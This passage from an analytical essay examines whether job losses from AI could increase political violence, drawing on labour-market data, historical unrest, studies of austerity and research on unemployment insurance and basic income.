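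These two studies measured votes and the Swedish one measured strikes. None of the three measured riots, assassinations or terrorism, so they don't show whether a few of the people who lost out to machines turned violent. The closest evidence comes from the American study of robots and deaths and the Mexican study of import competition, but both counted homicides, most of which have no political aim.

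China is an obvious place to look for more evidence, since its factories now install more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year and its workers strike even though they have no independent unions. Campante and colleagues studied how falling exports affected strikes in China, not how robots did. Researchers could use the same approach to compare cities that installed many robots with cities that installed few, though official censorship of protest reports would make small incidents hard to count.

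Caprettini and Voth describe unrest over technological unemployment as rare so far, and give reasons why the threshing machine was different. Within a couple of decades it took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and it created no new skilled jobs. Recent technologies displaced telephone operators and secretaries more gradually, and those workers made up a small part of the labour force. The English labourers of 1830 also had no vote and no union, and their only lawful remedies were to petition the people who owned the machines or to leave. A worker displaced by robots in Michigan could vote against the government, and the evidence suggests that many people in such places did.

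## How far the evidence carries over to AI

No country had mass joblessness from artificial intelligence by late 2026, so nobody has measured its effect on political violence. Estimating it means extrapolating from studies of coffee pickers, Mexican factory workers, English farm labourers and voters in towns with many robots. How reliable that is depends on how many people AI displaces, which economists still dispute, and on how much those people resemble the ones in the studies.

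### What AI has done to jobs so far

The most detailed figures come from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to track employment from before November 2022. That month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and generative AI (software that produces text, code and images) began to spread widely. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work such software could do.

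They found no widespread job loss. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, up from a gap of 15 per cent eleven months earlier. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

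Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens Google economists' view that rates caused it (Fortune, 2026). Other doubts are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for the education each occupation requires, exposed and unexposed jobs had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the payroll data. Even if the full 19 per cent applied to 5 million young Americans in exposed jobs, about 1.2 million jobs would be missing, less than 1 per cent of American employment, and some of the people who would have held them are working elsewhere.

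French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in exposed occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, it fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed jobs between November 2022 and March 2026, or about 75,000 fewer hires a year, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. But departures of young people from the most exposed jobs also fell, by 23 per cent. If employers had previously hired 100 young people a year and lost 100, they would now hire 72 and lose 77, so their young workforce would shrink by 5 a year. If departures had not fallen, it would shrink by 28. That helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

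Canadian evidence is weaker still. A Statistics Canada study, covered in CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), found that young people were struggling to get hired, but that hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier study from the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that up to December 2025 employment had generally grown regardless of a job's exposure. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find work relative to those in less exposed ones. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that other researchers have found that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has fallen in the United States and Britain.

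So far, AI may have kept some young people from getting a first job, but there is little sign that it has put many people out of work. This matters for political violence because graduates who were never hired have no dismissal to resent and no former colleagues to protest with. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

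### What forecasters expect

Employment has changed much more slowly than the technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems' score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Genre and Parpais analysed a survey of about 7,000 firms and found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. Most used it for support functions, and they expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years.

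Other forecasts range from mild to severe. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Goldman Sachs economists estimated the same year that widespread adoption would displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers, but would raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point while they looked for new jobs. The World Economic Forum expected major economic trends, including AI, to eliminate 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years.

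These figures measure different things. Someone whose job disappears may find another, and a task is only part of a job. The milder forecasts are also based on what AI could do a few years ago, so some of their assumptions are probably out of date. Amodei's warning has a different weakness, because he heads a company that sells AI and has a commercial reason to describe it as powerful. The important disagreement for the risk of violence is about how quickly displaced people would find other work. If Goldman Sachs is right, many people would be displaced but few would stay jobless for long.

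### Comparing AI with the cases already studied

The countries with the most office jobs to lose are mostly rich and ageing, with strong governments, which makes insurgency and coups unlikely. The speed, breadth and possible permanence of the job losses would make grievances more common. Grievances matter more for riots and lone attacks, the main kinds of political violence in rich countries, than for insurgency and coups.

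Wealth and an older population lower the risk the most. Urdal estimates that armed conflict is much less likely to start in countries with few young people. Rich democracies have almost never broken down. But AI will also affect poorer countries such as the Philippines, where call centres and back offices employ well over a million people and a communist insurgency has been under way since 1969. Studies of poor countries apply more directly there than in France.

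Rich countries also have strong police forces and few armed groups that could hire displaced workers, as the cartels did in Mexico. This lowers the risk, but mass joblessness could weaken the police. In the average rich country, about half of tax revenue comes from income tax and social contributions, which fall mainly on wages. Unless the government found a way to tax the profits of automation, it would have less to spend on police when it might need them more.

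Faster automation raises the risk because people need time to retrain and governments need time to change benefits and labour law. English farmers took a couple of decades to adopt threshing machines, while French firms took up generative AI in little more than three years. If the gap for young Americans kept widening at a constant rate, it would reach about a third by the end of 2029. The nearest precedent for sudden joblessness in a rich country is the pandemic. American employers cut more than 20 million jobs in April 2020, and unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent. In late May a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, and protests followed in thousands of places, with riots in some large cities. ACLED classed more than nine in ten of the demonstrations as peaceful. Joblessness may have left more people free to march, but it is impossible to separate its effect from those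 of the lockdowns and the killing.

Job losses spread across many occupations could raise or lower the risk of violence. English labourers near factory towns could take other work, but a displaced translator may find bookkeepers and programmers competing for the same few vacancies, which raises the risk. However, workers from a hundred occupations have no common workplace or union, so they may find it harder to organise than the croppers of Yorkshire, who lived in the same villages. Evenly spread losses may also be less dangerous than losses concentrated in one ethnic group. Researchers cannot tell from exposure to AI alone who would suffer most, so they have begun to study which groups and places are likely to adapt, as Brookings describes in a review of the evidence.

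The people most exposed to AI are less likely than average to be violent. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that women hold nearly 63 per cent of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs in France, against 49.5 per cent of all jobs. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the list. If men commit nine in ten violent political offences, a group of workers with the same mix of men and women as the exposed jobs would produce about a fifth fewer offenders than a typical group of employees of the same size. Office software also mostly does not threaten the jobs of young men with little schooling, whose job losses had the largest effect on killings in Mexico. Better robots could threaten those jobs.

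Permanence is the least certain feature of joblessness from AI, and it may matter the most. The recruitment model predicts violence mainly where people expect to earn less for years, as workers would if their whole skill lost its value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of technology, people's general abilities let them move into new work, and real wages rose. AI would break that pattern if it could also do the new jobs. Even then, lasting joblessness might lead to resignation, as it did in Marienthal, instead of revolt. Permanence therefore seems likely to raise the risk of violence, but by an unknown amount.

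Finally, much of the profit from AI goes to a few companies with famous chief executives. This gives displaced workers someone to blame and makes it easy to see how much others are gaining while they lose. It probably raises the risk of violence, but having someone to blame is not enough to cause it. American telephone operators did not riot when AT&T replaced them, even though the company was plainly responsible.

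### Surplus graduates

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, thinks frustrated graduates are more dangerous to a state than labourers. He argues in *Ages of Discord* (2016) and later work that societies become unstable when they produce many more people who expect elite positions than there are positions to fill. Those who miss out have education, money and contacts, and some of them turn against the system and organise popular anger that would otherwise lead nowhere. AI could have the same effect by reducing the number of elite positions.

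Turchin's index of political stress multiplies three factors: ordinary people's readiness to mobilise, which rises as their wages fall behind; the number of would-be elites and the rivalry between them; and the state's financial distress and loss of public trust. If AI doubled the first two and left the third unchanged, the index would quadruple. If taxes on AI profits also halved the state's financial distress, the index would only double. However, multiplying the factors is an assumption, and there is no evidence that violence would quadruple if the index did.

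The theory has made one successful forecast, which is rare among theories of unrest. In 2010 Turchin predicted that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against the Banks archive and found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had increased. But this single prediction could easily have come true by chance, protest also increased in many countries without a glut of graduates, and it is impossible to tell from the increase which of the three quantities was responsible.

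Studies of individuals give the idea some support. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor found that people who earned less than their schooling would predict were more likely to take part in political protests. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied violent Islamists from the Muslim world and found that about 45 per cent of those whose degree subject was known had studied engineering, several times the expected share. Engineers were not over-represented among militants from Saudi Arabia, where they could easily find good jobs. Gambetta and Hertog did not think blocked careers were the whole explanation, because engineers were also over-represented among Islamists who grew up in the West. They suggested that certain personality traits draw people both to engineering and to rigid ideologies.

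Comparisons between countries give conflicting results on whether expanding education makes young populations more prone to violence. The case for Turchin's theory is therefore weak as an explanation of violence, but stronger as an explanation of who leads protests. According to Le Monde Informatique, the French occupations most exposed to AI include interpreters, translators, journalists and economic analysts. People in these jobs know how to write a pamphlet and speak to the press. In Bangladesh, students led the revolt over government jobs. If AI displaces graduates first, movements of the jobless may be better organised than the ones researchers have studied, but not necessarily more violent.

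### Harm without a culprit

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, argued in 2026 that his field had concentrated on how terrorists might use AI and neglected how AI might give people reasons for violence. Job loss is one such reason, along with surveillance, the use of AI in war, the belief that AI could cause human extinction, and injuries that people blame on chatbots.

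Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it often does harm that nobody clearly chose. For example, software may reject a benefit claim under rules that engineers wrote months earlier without knowing anything about the claimant. He calls this the accountability gap, and argues that people then direct their anger at easily identified targets, such as chief executives, local politicians and data centres. He adds that companies adopt AI faster than courts, regulators and benefit agencies can adjust. People whose complaints go unanswered may conclude that they have no peaceful way to be heard, which many theories of political violence treat as a turning point.

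The accountability gap could just as well reduce violence. Theories of grievance predict that people use force when they have someone to blame, and Veilleux-Lepage accepts that an identifiable target helps turn discontent into action. The argument that the gap increases violence therefore depends on people finding substitute targets. They sometimes do, as in 2020, when people who wrongly believed that 5G networks spread Covid-19 destroyed about 90 phone masts in Britain. This shows that people will attack a substitute, but not that they become more violent when the real culprit is unclear. The gap also seems to apply more to benefit decisions than to layoffs, since a dismissed clerk usually knows which employer bought the software.

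Lawful opposition to AI has also had some success. Veilleux-Lepage cites Data Center Watch, a research project, which found that opponents had blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of data centres between March and June 2025. This suggests that peaceful routes are still open, at least to people who object to a building in their neighbourhood. People who have lost their jobs have no comparable way to stop an employer from using AI.

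Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have economic worries or frustrations with institutions like those his theory describes, yet fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He argues that grievances are necessary for violence but not sufficient, and that his categories are meant to help explain attacks, not predict how many there will be. But the categories are so broad that almost any attack on an AI company would fit one of them, which makes the theory hard to disprove. The theory also draws mainly on past cases in which people did turn violent.

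### Attacks linked to AI

Two attacks in April 2026 gave the argument some urgency. Early on 10 April, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the federal complaint, he then walked to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators say he was carrying the home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a data centre in his district less than a week before the shooting.

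Federal prosecutors brought charges over the San Francisco attack. No court had established the allegations in either case when Veilleux-Lepage wrote, and his account mentions no suspect for the Indianapolis shooting. Neither attack had a known link to job loss. The man accused in San Francisco had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction, and residents of Gibson's district had been protesting the project's effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. If the allegations are true, both attacks were political violence, and they show that AI can provoke it without putting anyone out of work.

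A warehouse fire in Ontario, California, the same month was closer to a dispute about work. Prosecutors allege that an employee of a logistics firm set fire to a distribution centre while filming himself and complaining about his pay, and that he compared his action to the killing of Brian Thompson, the insurance executive. The fire caused an estimated $500 million in damage. The employee still had his job and did not mention AI. His alleged motive was low wages, which AI might hold down in some occupations without causing any joblessness.

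Three cases in a month are too few to establish a trend, and publicity about one attack can encourage another. But they suggest that counting only attacks by displaced workers would miss much of the violence connected with AI.

### When employers and governments no longer need workers

Instead of a revolt, some people expect the jobless to have so little power that governments and firms could ignore them. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each handle ten claims a day. If they all strike, 1,000 claims a day go unanswered. If software then handles 95 per cent of the claims and five clerks remain, a strike by all five stops only 50 a day, and the 95 former clerks have no labour to withhold.

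Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to governments in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. Governments that live on oil revenue often invest little in their citizens because they don't depend on the citizens' work or taxes. Drago and Laine fear that governments living on AI revenue would do the same. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, too, the rich share power only because a revolt would be worse for them than a concession. If machines did most of the work and the owners could protect the machines, the threat of a revolt would be much weaker.

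AI could also make repression easier. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Their evidence comes from a one-party state where human officers still make the arrests. Fully automated policing would make repression easier still. Governments often fall when soldiers refuse to fire, as happened in Madagascar in 2025, and automated forces would remove that risk unless they were designed not to fire in such cases.

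This is a good argument that joblessness caused by AI might not bring governments down, but a weaker argument that there would be less violence. If strikes and petitions stop working, sabotage may be one of the few ways left for the jobless to put pressure on an employer. Oil wealth makes governments less dependent on their citizens, but in Colombia higher oil prices also brought more violence to oil-producing areas. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since a militia can steal fuel from a pipeline much more easily than it can profit from a data centre.

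Workers would also lose their power gradually. French firms expect only a moderate fall in employment over the next three years, so they still need most of their staff. Electricians and lorry drivers could stop much work by striking, and jobless people in a democracy keep their votes. For some years, displaced workers may have enough allies to win concessions. The risk of violence could be greatest later, if governments start to ignore the jobless before repression is strong enough to deter them.

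### What would happen if AI displaced 10 million people

Ten million people is about 6 per cent of American workers, close to Goldman Sachs's estimate of the share AI could displace. Suppose that one person in a million commits an act of political violence in an ordinary year. Ten million people would then include 10 offenders a year before any effect of displacement. The table shows how that number would rise if displacement multiplied each person's risk by different amounts. The correlations in Wolfowicz and colleagues' review, converted into relative risks, suggest which multipliers are plausible.

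| Relative risk | Evidence that points to a similar figure | Offenders a year | Extra offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect of displacement | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Slightly above the two American studies of unemployment (about 1.35) | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | Slightly above the average of all the studies (about 2.7) | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | The two European studies | 50 | 40 |

Even with a relative risk of 5, fewer than one displaced person in 100,000 would commit an offence in a given year. The resulting increase would be hard to detect in national totals. At a base rate of about one adult in a million, the United States, with about 270 million adults, would have about 270 offenders a year, and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 16. An increase of 5 would be too small to distinguish from chance, and an increase of 20 might be attributed to ordinary year-to-year variation.

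These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. The base rate is invented, and tripling it would give 60 extra offenders at a relative risk of 3. The relative risks come from people who were unemployed in ordinary times, so they may be too high for workers who lose steady careers to software. They also leave out violence by relatives and sympathisers who still have jobs. The number of offenders is a poor measure of harm, because some arsonists do far more damage than others.

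The calculation fails for riots because it assumes that each person decides alone, whereas rioters draw in other people. Suppose that 10 people start a riot and each rioter brings in, on average, 0.8 of another person. The 10 bring in 8, those 8 bring in 6.4, and so on, for a total of 10 divided by (1 − 0.8), or 50. If mass layoffs raise the number of starters by half, to 15, and the number each rioter brings in to 0.95, the total becomes 15 divided by 0.05, or 300. A relative risk of 1.5 has then led to six times as many rioters. If each rioter brings in one person or more, the formula has no limit, and the riot grows until the police stop it or no willing people are left. Researchers have not measured how many people each rioter brings in among displaced workers, so the table cannot be reliably extended to riots.

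The English riots of August 2011 show how far such an event can differ from the average. They began after police shot a man dead in London and lasted about five days. An official inquiry estimated that 13,000 to 15,000 people took part, many of them looting shops. Ministry of Justice figures show that 35 per cent of the adults who appeared in court were claiming out-of-work benefits, compared with 12 per cent of the working-age population. That implies a relative risk of about 4, though this may be too high if the police found it easier to identify people they already knew, who were more likely to be out of work. British unemployment was about 8 per cent in both 2011 and 2012, but no comparable riots took place in 2012.

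## Income support and public spending as protection

The English riots of August 2011 came early in a programme of deep cuts to British public spending, and Ponticelli and Voth list them among cases where austerity and disorder coincided. The cuts continued through 2012, so they explain the timing of the riots no better than unemployment does. But mass joblessness would put pressure on governments to make similar cuts, because people without wages pay less tax and claim more benefits. Researchers have studied what happens when governments keep spending in such a slump and when they cut.

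### Budget cuts and unrest in Europe

Ponticelli and Voth compared changes in central government spending with CHAOS, their yearly count of unrest, in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. When spending rose as a share of GDP, the average country had just under 1.4 events a year. Small cuts made no difference. When cuts exceeded 3 per cent of GDP, the average was 2.7 events, and when they reached 5 per cent or more, it was about 4.

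Governments often cut spending deeply in years that are bad for other reasons, so the researchers compared each country with itself over time and controlled for economic growth, population, the degree of democracy and the previous year's unrest. With these controls, a spending cut of 2.5 per cent of GDP (one standard deviation) was associated with 0.16 more unrest events a year per 10 million people. That is about a fifth of the average of 0.72, a much smaller rise than the raw counts suggest. Tax rises made no detectable difference.

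Ponticelli and Voth also compared deeper spending cuts with deeper recessions. The table shows how many events a year each combination would add in a country of 10 million people. They label the figures as totals, but the figures must be additions to a country's usual level, because some of the matching figures for tax rises are negative.

| Change in GDP that year | Cut of 1% of GDP | Cut of 5% | Cut of 10% |
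|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| −2% | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| −10% | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

If the economy shrinks by 2 per cent, deepening a spending cut from 1 to 10 per cent of GDP adds about 0.6 unrest events. Deepening the recession from 2 to 10 per cent, with the cut held at 1 per cent, adds only 0.16. Each point of spending cuts therefore adds more than three times as much unrest as each point of lost growth. Governments hardly ever cut 10 per cent of GDP in a year, however, and the contrast is smaller for changes of ordinary size. A swing from 3 per cent growth to a 2 per cent contraction adds 0.10 events, and a cut of 2.5 per cent adds about 0.17. Outside Europe, a one-point cut and a one-point loss of growth went with about the same number of extra protests, according to automated counts of news reports up to 2014.

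For the years after 1970, the analysis could also include unemployment, which had no detectable link with unrest after allowing for growth and spending. But the estimate is very imprecise. A five-percentage-point rise in unemployment could have gone with anything from 0.7 fewer to 0.8 more unrest events per 10 million people.

These estimates could still mislead, because a government that fears unrest may avoid making cuts. To address this, Ponticelli and Voth used other countries' budget decisions in the previous year to predict a country's own cuts, giving nearer countries more weight. When those countries cut spending by 1 per cent of GDP, a country typically cut its own by about 0.5 per cent the next year. Because protests can also spread across borders, the researchers left out countries that had unrest in the earlier year and controlled for growth in the others. The estimated effect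 was ten times as large as before. A cut of 2.5 per cent of GDP would add 1.7 events per 10 million people, more than tripling the average. That is hard to believe, and the method may be the reason. Other countries' budgets predict cuts only weakly, falling just short of the strength that economists usually require of such an instrument, and weak instruments can produce wildly inaccurate estimates. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

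It is also unclear where the link between spending cuts and unrest holds. In a 2011 version of their paper, which covered 32 countries, Ponticelli and Voth reported that autocracies and democracies responded to cuts in broadly similar ways. In the version published in 2020, they find the link only in full democracies, perhaps because autocracies suppress protests or keep them out of the newspapers. But the estimate for the other countries comes from only 267 observations, and the true effect there could be as large as in democracies. Telephones were also associated with a weaker link in the 2011 version but a stronger one in 2020.

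Demonstrations, riots and general strikes make up about 85 per cent of the events in CHAOS and account for most of the estimated effect. Of these, only riots are political violence, and the researchers published no separate estimate for them. In the 2011 version, riots were slightly less common after the deepest cuts than after moderately deep ones, while demonstrations kept increasing as cuts deepened. Protests against austerity in Europe between 1980 and 1995 were few but drew larger crowds than any other kind, and they led to relatively few injuries or arrests. Assassinations and attempted coups became somewhat more common after cuts but remained rare.

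Many of the protesters had jobs. In France in 1995, civil servants and utility workers went on strike as soon as Prime Minister Alain Juppé presented his plan to parliament, before most of the cuts took effect. Avoiding cuts may therefore prevent unrest mainly among people who are still working.

In the 2011 version of "Austerity and Anarchy", Ponticelli and Voth found that spending cuts increased unrest by more than spending increases of the same size reduced it. A government would then prevent more unrest by avoiding cuts than by launching new programmes of the same size. During mass joblessness, however, avoiding cuts to each person's benefit takes more money. If a government keeps spending 2 per cent of GDP on unemployment benefit while the number of claimants triples, each claimant gets a third as much, but Ponticelli and Voth's measure would show no cut.

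### Poor relief in England and America

The oldest evidence on relief comes from England, where from 1601 every parish had to tax property to support its poor. By 1803 about one person in nine received help under this system, the Old Poor Law. It seems to have reduced unrest for more than a century and then stopped doing so.

*What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) compares poor relief in 39 counties on six dates between 1685 and 1815 with food riots in the years after each date. Through the late seventeenth century and most of the eighteenth, counties that raised more money for the poor had fewer food riots. The effect disappeared in the early nineteenth century. By then relief was speeding up population growth, which may have left more people competing for the same work.

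For most of these dates, the figures cover all local taxes, only part of which went to the poor. Parishes that feared riots may also have increased relief to prevent them. That would make relief look less effective than it was, so it doesn't undermine the result for the early period, but it could explain some of the later weakening of the effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (Greif and Iyigun 2012), reported the reduction in riots but not its later weakening, and found that counties with more food riots produced fewer patented inventions. Relief might therefore have made it safer to introduce new machines, as some writers of the time hoped.

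Poor relief did not prevent the Swing riots of 1830, although annual spending on it had risen from about £4.1 million in 1803 to £7.9 million in 1817. Caprettini and Voth's tentative finding that machines caused less unrest where relief was generous could still be right, since relief may have softened the effect of a machine in one village without preventing a wave of riots across the country.

Researchers studying the American Depression have measured crime instead of riots. In *Striking at the Roots of Crime* (2010), Fishback, Johnson and Kantor studied 81 large cities from 1930 to 1940 and estimated that 10 per cent more spending on relief reduced property crime by about 1.5 per cent. They suggest that paying people to work may have reduced crime more than simply giving them money, because it left them less free time.

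### Welfare spending, extremist votes and armed conflict

Austerity in Germany may have helped the Nazis. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and three colleagues studied about a thousand districts and a hundred cities in the four elections between 1930 and 1933, after Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's government had begun cutting spending and raising taxes. The Nazis did better in places that austerity had hit harder, and those places also had higher death rates. King and colleagues found that the unemployed mostly turned to other parties, but cuts and higher taxes also hurt shopkeepers and officials who still had work, and people like them may account for the extra Nazi votes.

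Studies comparing countries have linked higher welfare spending to less political violence. In 2006 the political scientist Brian Burgoon found that countries that spent more on social welfare had fewer terrorist attacks at home, and that their citizens carried out fewer attacks abroad. Tim Krieger and Daniel Meierrieks examined 15 western European countries between 1980 and 2003 and found less domestic terrorism where governments spent more on health, unemployment benefits and help with finding work. Spending on public housing showed no such link. Zeynep Taydas and Dursun Peksen reported in 2012 that civil wars were less likely to start where governments spent more on education, health and social security, while military spending had no clear effect.

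A government that can run a large welfare system can usually also collect taxes, pay its police and hold fair elections, and any of these could be preventing violence. Countries heading for war may also move money from schools to the army, so low welfare spending could be an early sign of conflict. These objections apply less to the western European study, because all its countries had capable governments, but 15 countries are too few to separate the effect of benefits from that of other differences between countries such as Sweden and Greece. These studies are weaker evidence than comparisons of individuals who did and didn't receive help.

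### What happens when the payments stop

The best comparison of individuals is *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022), which linked male workers' employment records to criminal cases filed between 2009 and 2017 and compared men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who kept theirs. In the year after the layoff, displaced men were 23 per cent more likely to face prosecution, and the gap remained four years later. Prosecutions for crimes with an economic motive rose by 43 per cent and those for violent crimes by 17 per cent. Sons who lived with displaced workers were also 18 per cent more likely to face prosecution, although their own jobs and pay had not changed.

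The increase in crime after layoffs came almost entirely from young workers and recent hires. Education and earnings made little difference. The local murder rate also made little difference, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on living in a violent area, unlike in Mexico, where killings rose only in towns with a drug trade.

To measure the effect of unemployment insurance, the researchers used a rule about repeat claims. A worker who had received benefits after one layoff could claim again only if the next layoff came at least 16 months later. A man laid off a week before the 16 months were up received little or nothing, while one laid off a week later could receive about 80 per cent of his old pay for up to five months. Since the two men were otherwise alike, any difference in their behaviour was probably due to the money.

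About 37 of every 10,000 men who just missed the cutoff for benefits faced prosecution within six months, compared with about 29 of those who just met it, or 21 per cent fewer. That difference was enough to cancel the effect of job loss on prosecutions. The evidence is not conclusive, because a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve if benefits made no difference. It is stronger for workers under 30, among whom 43 per 10,000 were prosecuted if they just missed the cutoff and 30 if they just met it. Older workers showed no clear difference.

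The protection against crime ended when the payments stopped. Among 3.2 million men who had used up five months of benefits, arrests in the act of committing a crime rose by 36 per cent immediately after the last payment, compared with similar men in work. The rise was 55 per cent among younger men. Three years after the layoff, men on either side of the eligibility cutoff for benefits were about equally likely to have faced prosecution.

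Britto and colleagues conclude that laid-off men turned to crime mainly because they had run out of money, not because they had more free time. Men who qualified for benefits stayed out of work longer than those who didn't, yet they committed fewer crimes. This is evidence against Fishback and colleagues' explanation that work relief succeeded because it kept men busy. But lack of money can't be the only cause, because layoffs also led to more traffic offences and other crimes with no financial motive, which Britto and colleagues attribute to stress.

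The payments were an expensive way to prevent crime. Men who qualified received about 2,100 reais more on average, so the government spent about 2.7 million reais for each prosecution it avoided. The true figure is probably closer to 1.4 million, because about half the court records had no usable name. The money also paid for food and rent, which is the main reason to provide it.

None of these crimes was political, and the result may not hold in rich countries. Britto and colleagues cite a study of Danish workers by Patrick Bennett and Amine Ouazad, which found that unemployment insurance did not affect crime, at least when the payments came without any duty to train or look for work. The Danes may have had savings or other benefits to live on. Timing probably matters in rich countries too. Most American states pay unemployment insurance for no more than 26 weeks, so a bookkeeper whose occupation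 disappears for good would soon be in the same position as the Brazilian men after their last payment.

### What money doesn't replace

Income support seems to do less to reduce political anger. Workers exposed to automation have tended to move towards the populist right, and in 2019 the political scientist Jane Gingrich asked whether government compensation weakened this tendency. According to the summary of her result in *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), more generous welfare did not seem to reduce the backlash much.

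One reason may be that benefits reach the wrong people. Thomas Kurer, another political scientist, followed workers in routine jobs over time and found that those who kept their jobs turned to populist parties, while those who became unemployed more often stopped voting. Unemployment benefit is not paid to a clerk who still has a job but fears losing it. Like the studies of robots and voting, this research does not cover violence.

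Jacobs, who works at Oxford University and at Google DeepMind, the AI company that supported the research, thinks benefits fail because people who lose a job lose more than pay. In June and July 2026, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. It asked the 7,106 who had jobs to imagine a guaranteed income that would let them quit, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising to 120 per cent.

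About three-quarters of respondents would leave their jobs for their full salary or less, while a fifth would refuse even 120 per cent of it. Refusal rates were almost the same among people on low incomes (21 per cent) and high incomes (22 per cent). The rate was 29 per cent in India, where the online sample was largely urban graduates, and between 16 and 18 per cent in the other three countries.

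Jacobs also sorted people by what they valued most about their work. Only about a quarter put pay and benefits first. Of those who valued the work for its own sake, 23 per cent refused every offer, compared with 14 per cent of those who worked mainly for the money. People who cared most about status would quit for the smallest income. More than half of them said they would use it to look for another job or start a business, so they seem to have viewed it as a way to move up.

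Expected pay rises don't explain the refusals well, because workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least money. Respondents may have doubted that any government would keep such a promise for decades, which the survey didn't measure. They were also imagining that they alone would stop working while their friends carried on. Losing a job along with half the town might feel less like a loss of standing, or it might leave everyone without purpose at once, as in Marienthal.

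The survey offers only limited support for the idea that lost meaning makes people politically dangerous. British workers who valued their job for its own sake were less inclined to want existing institutions torn down than those who worked for the money. People who thought AI was likely to replace their own job were no more inclined to want this than others. Jacobs did find that people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were more pessimistic about its effect on politics, and this link was stronger among those who valued their job for more than the pay. Part of the link may be an artefact, since the same people answered several similar questions about AI's effects. The survey had no question about violence, and wanting to keep a job is very different from being willing to attack someone over losing it.

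### Basic income and AI

A basic income is a regular payment to every adult, with no means test and no duty to look for work. Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, proposed $1,000 a month for every American adult as an answer to automation. Some leaders of AI companies have since supported similar ideas.

The main advantage of a basic income over unemployment insurance is coverage. Young people who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, but a basic income would reach them. It would also not stop after five months, so it would avoid the sudden loss of income that preceded the rise in arrests in Brazil. Since everyone would receive it, nobody could resent a neighbour for getting it, as happened with China's targeted payments to suspected troublemakers.

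The main weakness of a basic income is that it pays each person little but is expensive overall. At $12,000 a year, Yang's payment would replace 20 per cent of a typical full-time American salary of about $60,000, while the lowest offer in Jacobs's survey was 60 per cent. Paying it to about 270 million adults would cost more than $3.2 trillion a year. If AI displaced 10 million workers, paying them 60 per cent of that salary would cost $360 billion, about a ninth as much. The gap would shrink if a basic income replaced existing benefits and if better-off people paid some of it back in tax. But administrators of a targeted scheme would have to decide who had lost work to AI, which is difficult when a firm stops hiring instead of dismissing people.

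Jacobs's respondents were naming a price for giving up a job they still had, so the results don't show that $1,000 a month would fail. A displaced worker has already lost the job, and the alternative to $1,000 is nothing. The survey does suggest that even a much larger payment would leave a substantial minority feeling they had lost something.

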